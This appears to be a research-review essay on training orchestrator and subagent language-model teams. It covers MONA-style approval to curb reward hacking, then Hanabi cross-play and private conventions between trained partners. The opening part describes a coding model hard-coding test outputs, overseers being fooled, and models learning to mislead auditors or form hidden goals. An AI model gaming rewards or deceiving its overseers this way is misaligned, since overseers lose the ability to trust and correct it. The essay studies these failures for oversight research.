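A developer could adapt M-GRPO to MONA by dropping the final answer's score from the subagent's reward and keeping the format score and the grade. The orchestrator would still receive the final reward for its answer, but an overseer would have to approve its briefs before any subagent carried them out. The grader could probably use a reference answer, as LEAD-RL's judge does, because a reference answer doesn't depend on what happened after the report. The grader couldn't use the final answer's score or rerun the team.

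The orchestrator can't serve as the subagent's overseer if it trains on the final answer. A reader of the MONA blog post proposed having a trusted, weaker model make the decisions while a stronger one learned to give advice the weaker model would approve. A MONA author replied that if the weaker model also trained on the task, it would learn to accept the stronger model's advice every time and would no longer constrain it. An orchestrator in joint training might similarly learn to approve whatever reports raise its reward. The approval would need to come from a separate model or from people.

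The developer also has to decide what counts as one step. A subagent may make a hundred tool calls before it reports. If the grader sees only the report, those calls count as one step, and MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input with its expected output instead of solving the problem, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to keep this from increasing the reward. Shorter steps are easier to check but need more grades. Lindner advised Filan to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic harm or start something that people couldn't reverse.

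The wording of the grader's question matters too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by the imagined result. Filan said the danger arises when the overseer expects a high reward but doesn't see that it would come about in a bad way, whereas an overseer who foresees neither or both won't approve of the preparation for it. Lindner agreed but thought the dangerous case was less likely than the other two.

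A subagent's grader could easily fall into that middle range. If it scores reports on whether they will lead to a right answer, a report that confidently gives one name may score higher, for the same reason it does under the final reward. If it scores reports on whether they list every relevant source, confidently giving one name doesn't raise the score. But someone then has to define good subtask work in advance, which joint training was supposed to make unnecessary.

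MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't try to maximise the total. In theory, if the overseer scores each action by how well they could finish the task from there, an ideally trained agent earns at least as much as the overseer would, but it could earn far less than an agent that optimised the whole task. In the experiments, MONA did better by the researchers' real standard only because the measured reward was faulty. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025; they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

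### Byrnes on what an overseer can foresee

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the same idea about two years earlier, when its supporters called it process-based supervision. He knew it from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. As Byrnes understands it, Karnofsky's version differs from Ought's, which depends on keeping the hidden computation in each step small. In Karnofsky's version, a model can think unseen for five hours, as long as it can't act on the outside world during that time and training never rewards it for the consequences of its earlier actions.

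Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrow problem, because the later benefits of grabbing money or influence won't reinforce that behavior in training. The model can still learn to write proposals that mislead its auditors, though he considers this much less dangerous. He is more worried about goals that the model forms as a by-product. An auditor's opinion depends partly on what the auditor expects to happen, so a model that predicts audits well may come to have preferences about the future. Those preferences would do no harm in ordinary audits, and the model might act on them only in an unfamiliar situation, when it would be too late for training to correct them. Karnofsky was more hopeful that solving the narrow problem would be substantial progress.

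Byrnes also objects that the method would make capable systems much less useful. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many similar but useless ones. Unless the auditor can, the AI gains nothing from asking the useful question. An audit good enough to tell them apart might involve repeating much of the project. He expects the problem to be worst for actions that mainly gather information, because their value depends on what the AI already knows.

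This objection applies more strongly to the orchestrator than to its subagents. A brief can be valuable because of something the orchestrator noticed in an earlier report, and the overseer would have to know the whole history to see why. A subagent's job is more self-contained, so a grader can compare the report with the brief and the sources. MONA may therefore suit subagents even if it would make the orchestrator perform worse.

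Byrnes asked in a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues whether MONA was the same idea. One of the authors said it was, and that the paper was meant to describe the idea more rigorously, distinguish it from other kinds of process supervision and test it. Another reader doubted the overseers, and an author replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but could see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. The agent would be inefficient but probably not useless. The author also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many simple errors. This reply addresses careless overseers better than it addresses Byrnes's concern, because his auditor fails when the relevant knowledge takes so long to acquire.

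Lindner is optimistic because he thinks judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. He expects agents trained on such judgements to surpass their overseers, especially if the overseers are strong researchers or work in teams.

They also discussed "Move 37", an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Byrnes and the MONA paper both use it as an example of a good action that human approval would probably not have taught. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought a top player might have approved it. Commentators found it strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee took it seriously. Some openings discovered by programs are harder to judge from one move, but often make sense to people after about ten moves of a game that lasts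 around 200. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea, since it would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA in a game where the final reward is accurate.

He also wanted tests in more realistic settings. His team had tried some at the start but couldn't get ordinary multi-step training to work well enough on the language models of the time. By June 2025 he expected this to be much easier. For subagents, a developer could use M-GRPO to train one version with the blended reward and another with only the grade and format score, then give both the same briefs. If the blended version more often left out conflicting evidence that appeared in its sources, the final reward would be the likely cause.

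## Hanabi and agents that depend on their training partners

Agents trained on a shared reward can adapt to each other so closely that they fail with other partners. The clearest evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers used to study this problem several years before the MATPO and M-GRPO experiments.

Hanabi cards come in five colours and five ranks. The team tries to build one stack per colour in rank order and can score at most 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order.

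A hint that two cards are blue often doesn't tell a player what to do with them, so regular partners give hints extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair for whom "blue" means "play your first card from the left". This works well for the pair, but not when one of them plays with someone else.

### High scores with one partner

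Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how badly such agents do with strangers. In ordinary training, called self-play, agents learn together from their joint score. The researchers ran each training method twelve times, with different random seeds and network designs. They then tested cross-play, in which an agent from one run plays with an agent from another, for 10,000 games per pair. The average scores were:

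| Training method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in the first column. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, helped because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about the cards.

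Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with the best published self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with similarly trained agents didn't make it a good partner for people.

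### Conventions that earn the same reward

A simpler game from the same study shows why self-play has this effect. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and always score 1. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers. If each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents that haven't trained together do best to choose the 0.9 lever, because it's the only one that stands out, but self-play never settles on it because it's worth less.

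In Hanabi, the colours are like the nine equal levers. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two agents follow strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as exchanging blue and red. Then

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

If both agents swap the meanings of "blue" and "red", their score stays the same. There are 120 ways to relabel five colours, so a convention based on colours can have up to 120 versions with identical rewards. Chance determines which version a pair learns. If only one agent swaps the meanings, the score is J(π₁, φ(π₂)), which can be far lower.

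Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the relabellings. In each training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. A hint still identifies the right cards, but the agents can't rely on a secret meaning for "blue", because the partner may see those cards as red.

This removes only conventions that depend on the relabelled features, and the designer has to list those features in advance. An agent trained with other-play learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works under any relabelling. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that the score of other-play agents in three-player Hanabi fell from 23.98 to 17.36 when all three came from different runs. The paper's own method trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so that the actions convey only their literal information.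 Agents trained this way had a much smaller drop in score.

### A component that works only with its partner

A self-play agent in Hanabi has its own weights, but the score of 23.97 measures how well the pair plays together. A tester can't confirm that the agent's hints are useful without knowing how its partner will interpret them. If a developer replaces the agent with one that does equally well in another pair, or reuses it in a different team, the score may fall below 3.

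Subagents could develop similar conventions. Suppose one subagent lists candidates from weakest to best supported, and its orchestrator has learned to answer with the last name. In another training run, the subagent uses the reverse order and the orchestrator learns to answer with the first name. Both subagents list every candidate with quotations, as their specification requires, and both systems answer correctly. If a developer swaps the subagents, each orchestrator picks the weakest candidate. Testing a subagent's reports without the orchestrator may reveal that it has drifted from its stated job, but both of these subagents would pass. The specification would have to define the order of the candidates, and its author may not realise that the order matters.

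### Exchanging subagents between training runs

A cross-play test can detect this dependence without anyone having to guess the convention. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the procedure for game-playing agents. For orchestrators and subagents, it would work like this:

1. Train several complete systems with the same method and different random seeds.
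2. Test each system with its own subagent, and drop any that performs badly even then.
3. Run every orchestrator with every subagent on the same questions, with the same tools and limits.
4. Subtract the average accuracy of the mixed pairs from the average accuracy of the matched pairs.

If one model plays both roles, step 3 means running one system's model as the orchestrator and another's as the subagents. The following figures are invented:

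| | Subagent from system A | Subagent from system B |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator from system A | 74% | 58% |
| Orchestrator from system B | 61% | 72% |

The matched pairs average 73% and the mixed pairs 59.5%, a gap of 13.5 points. All four cells are needed to distinguish a private convention from a difference in skill. Suppose instead that subagent B is worse at searching, and the top row is 74% and 66% while the bottom row is 70% and 62%. A developer who tried only subagent B with orchestrator A would see a loss of 8 points and might blame a private convention. But the matched and mixed pairs both average 68%, so the gap is zero. Differences in general skill cancel out as long as the orchestrator's and subagent's effects on the score are additive.

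With 100 questions per cell, the gap has a typical error of about 5 points from chance alone, if the errors in the four cells are independent. Two systems are also too few, because some runs happen to learn compatible conventions and others don't. Wolski and colleagues used eight seeds for each version of their code. When estimating uncertainty, they counted each seed in only one mixed pair per version, so that a few weak runs wouldn't affect a large share of the pairs.

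They mainly asked whether different seeds can stand in for independent implementations. They trained other-play agents with 22 versions of the code for Yokai, another cooperative game, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85. Different seeds were therefore a fair substitute, at least for one method in one game. Language-model systems that start from the same checkpoint have much more in common than systems from two developers, so a small gap between seeds would be weaker evidence that a subagent can work with another company's orchestrator.

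A small gap also doesn't show that the subagents do their stated job. If the subagents in every run learn to leave conflicting evidence out of their reports, they will be interchangeable even though their reports are incomplete.

### What a shared language changes

Language models have less need for private conventions than Hanabi players, because a subagent can write "I found only one source for this", whereas a Hanabi player has only a few hints. Language models also already share the ordinary meanings of words. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) had language models play Hanabi. In teams made up of copies of one model, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between, without the collapse seen in self-play agents. This evidence is preliminary, and the two models hadn't trained together, so they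 had no chance to develop private conventions.

Even models that haven't trained together can assume conventions that don't exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The players haven't agreed what the light means, so Alice's best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees the team 5 points.

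Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model described its own convention as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 played worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it switched the light on for either animal, so Bob couldn't use the light to tell which one it was.

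The meanings of words helped models coordinate in some games and hindered them in others. In one game, models that wrote their strategies as code independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scored close to the maximum. In a similar game, the opposite matching scored higher. Some models kept to alphabetical order while others chose the higher-scoring matching, so pairs that combined the two kinds of model did worse.

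Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by adding a short instruction to each model's prompt to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but made models too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention as they played. A developer could put a similar rule in the prompts of an orchestrator and its subagents, but joint training might teach them to ignore it if a private convention led to more right answers.

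The difficulty is greater in this game than for agents that write whole reports, because Alice's light can convey only one bit. But an orchestrator can still misread what a report doesn't state explicitly. For example, it may have learned in training that a missing source means the subagent found the fact on the company's own site, while a different subagent leaves out the source when it is guessing.

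### Partner swaps in trained language models

No published study appears to have trained several orchestrator-subagent systems on the final reward and then exchanged their subagents. It is therefore unknown how much performance M-GRPO, MATPO, WideSeek-R1 and LEAD-RL would lose with subagents from another training run. The WideSeek-R1 experiment only exchanged trained models with the original model they were all trained from.

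*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a team on its shared reward, one agent at a time, and proposes a way to replace one agent with a new model. The new model first learns to respond much as the old agent does in situations the team produces, and then team training resumes. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers the later updates but not the swap, which can still lower the team's score. Imitating the old agent would also preserve any private conventions, so the new model would be no easier to reuse elsewhere.

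*MAS-OPD* (2026) gave a team's trained coder the tester's job and its tester the coder's. Every trained team lost accuracy after the swap, while a team whose agents differed only in their prompts lost none. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning made agents more specialised in their roles. But an agent can specialise in testing code and still work well with any coder. Finding out whether a tester depends on its training partner would require pairing it with a coder from another run.

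Cross-play can also expose an agent that relies on its partner to do the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of agents in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where each agent received a small penalty for moving. Ordinary training always produced one agent that worked and one that avoided moving. When two idle agents from different runs were paired, they got little done. ReMA's reasoner, which learned to return blanks, would cause the same problem with a planner that left the calculation to it.

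To prevent this, Qu and colleagues train each agent with an adversary that imitates its partner but deviates in damaging ways, within a limit. They also tested the method on pairs of language models of different sizes that debate school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models answered correctly rose in all six pairings. The largest rise was from 71.1% to 84.8%, for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. These figures compare two training methods on mixed pairs, so they don't show how much accuracy either method loses when the partners change.

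Joint training doesn't always tie a component to its partner. *rSIM* (Chen, Li and Niu, 2025) trained a small planner together with a small reasoner. At each step the planner chooses one of nine strategies written by people, such as checking the work or splitting the problem. Attaching a trained planner with 1 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 70B, a model it hadn't trained with, raised the larger model's score on MATH from 77.0% to 83.2%. The fixed set of messages leaves little room for private meanings, but it also limits what the planner can contribute. Llama 70B did slightly better, at 84.0%, with another 70-billion-parameter model prompted to act as planner. An orchestrator that writes briefs in free text can convey more, but it can also become dependent on one reader in more ways.

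That dependence may be useful while the partners stay together. In *PilotRL* (2025), a planner and an executor trained separately did 5.63% worse than one model that learned both jobs together. The paper suggests that the planner adjusts to what the executor can do, but it doesn't test the planner with a different executor.

### New executors for a trained orchestrator

*E³-Orch* has the most direct results on changing subagents after training, but its subagents, which it calls executors, were never trained with the orchestrator. The orchestrator learned to delegate to frozen Qwen2.5-7B executors. The researchers then replaced them with GPT-5-mini, also frozen, and the system's score on GAIA rose from 20.5% to 45.7%. Most of that gain probably came from the stronger executor, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.5% alone and GPT-5-mini scored 26.5%. But the system also stayed ahead of all the other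 methods on all seven benchmarks, so the orchestrator's skill was not tied to Qwen.

One further test added a third executor to the pool, and another added a description of capabilities to each executor's profile. *E³-Orch* improved in both, while MasRouter, another trained system, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points. *E³-Orch*'s orchestrator may be able to adapt because it reads a written profile of each executor's abilities, cost and tools before assigning work. During training, it learned to send more of the MATH500 work to the cheaper executor and more of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks to the stronger one.

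A profile is a simple component specification that the orchestrator uses when it delegates. An accurate profile of a new executor gives the orchestrator a basis for using that executor without retraining. Joint training would change the executors but not their profiles, and an outdated profile could mislead both the orchestrator and the developer.

Freezing the subagents doesn't make the orchestrator independent of them. To measure how much it depends on Qwen, the researchers would have to compare it with an orchestrator trained with GPT-5-mini from the start. *ExpHarness* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a trainable layer around a frozen model. The layer includes a store of past experience and a "copilot". A layer trained with a large model and then moved to a small one did worse than a layer trained with the small model. Moonshot's orchestrator also had to adjust when its subagents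 changed from small models to larger ones during training.
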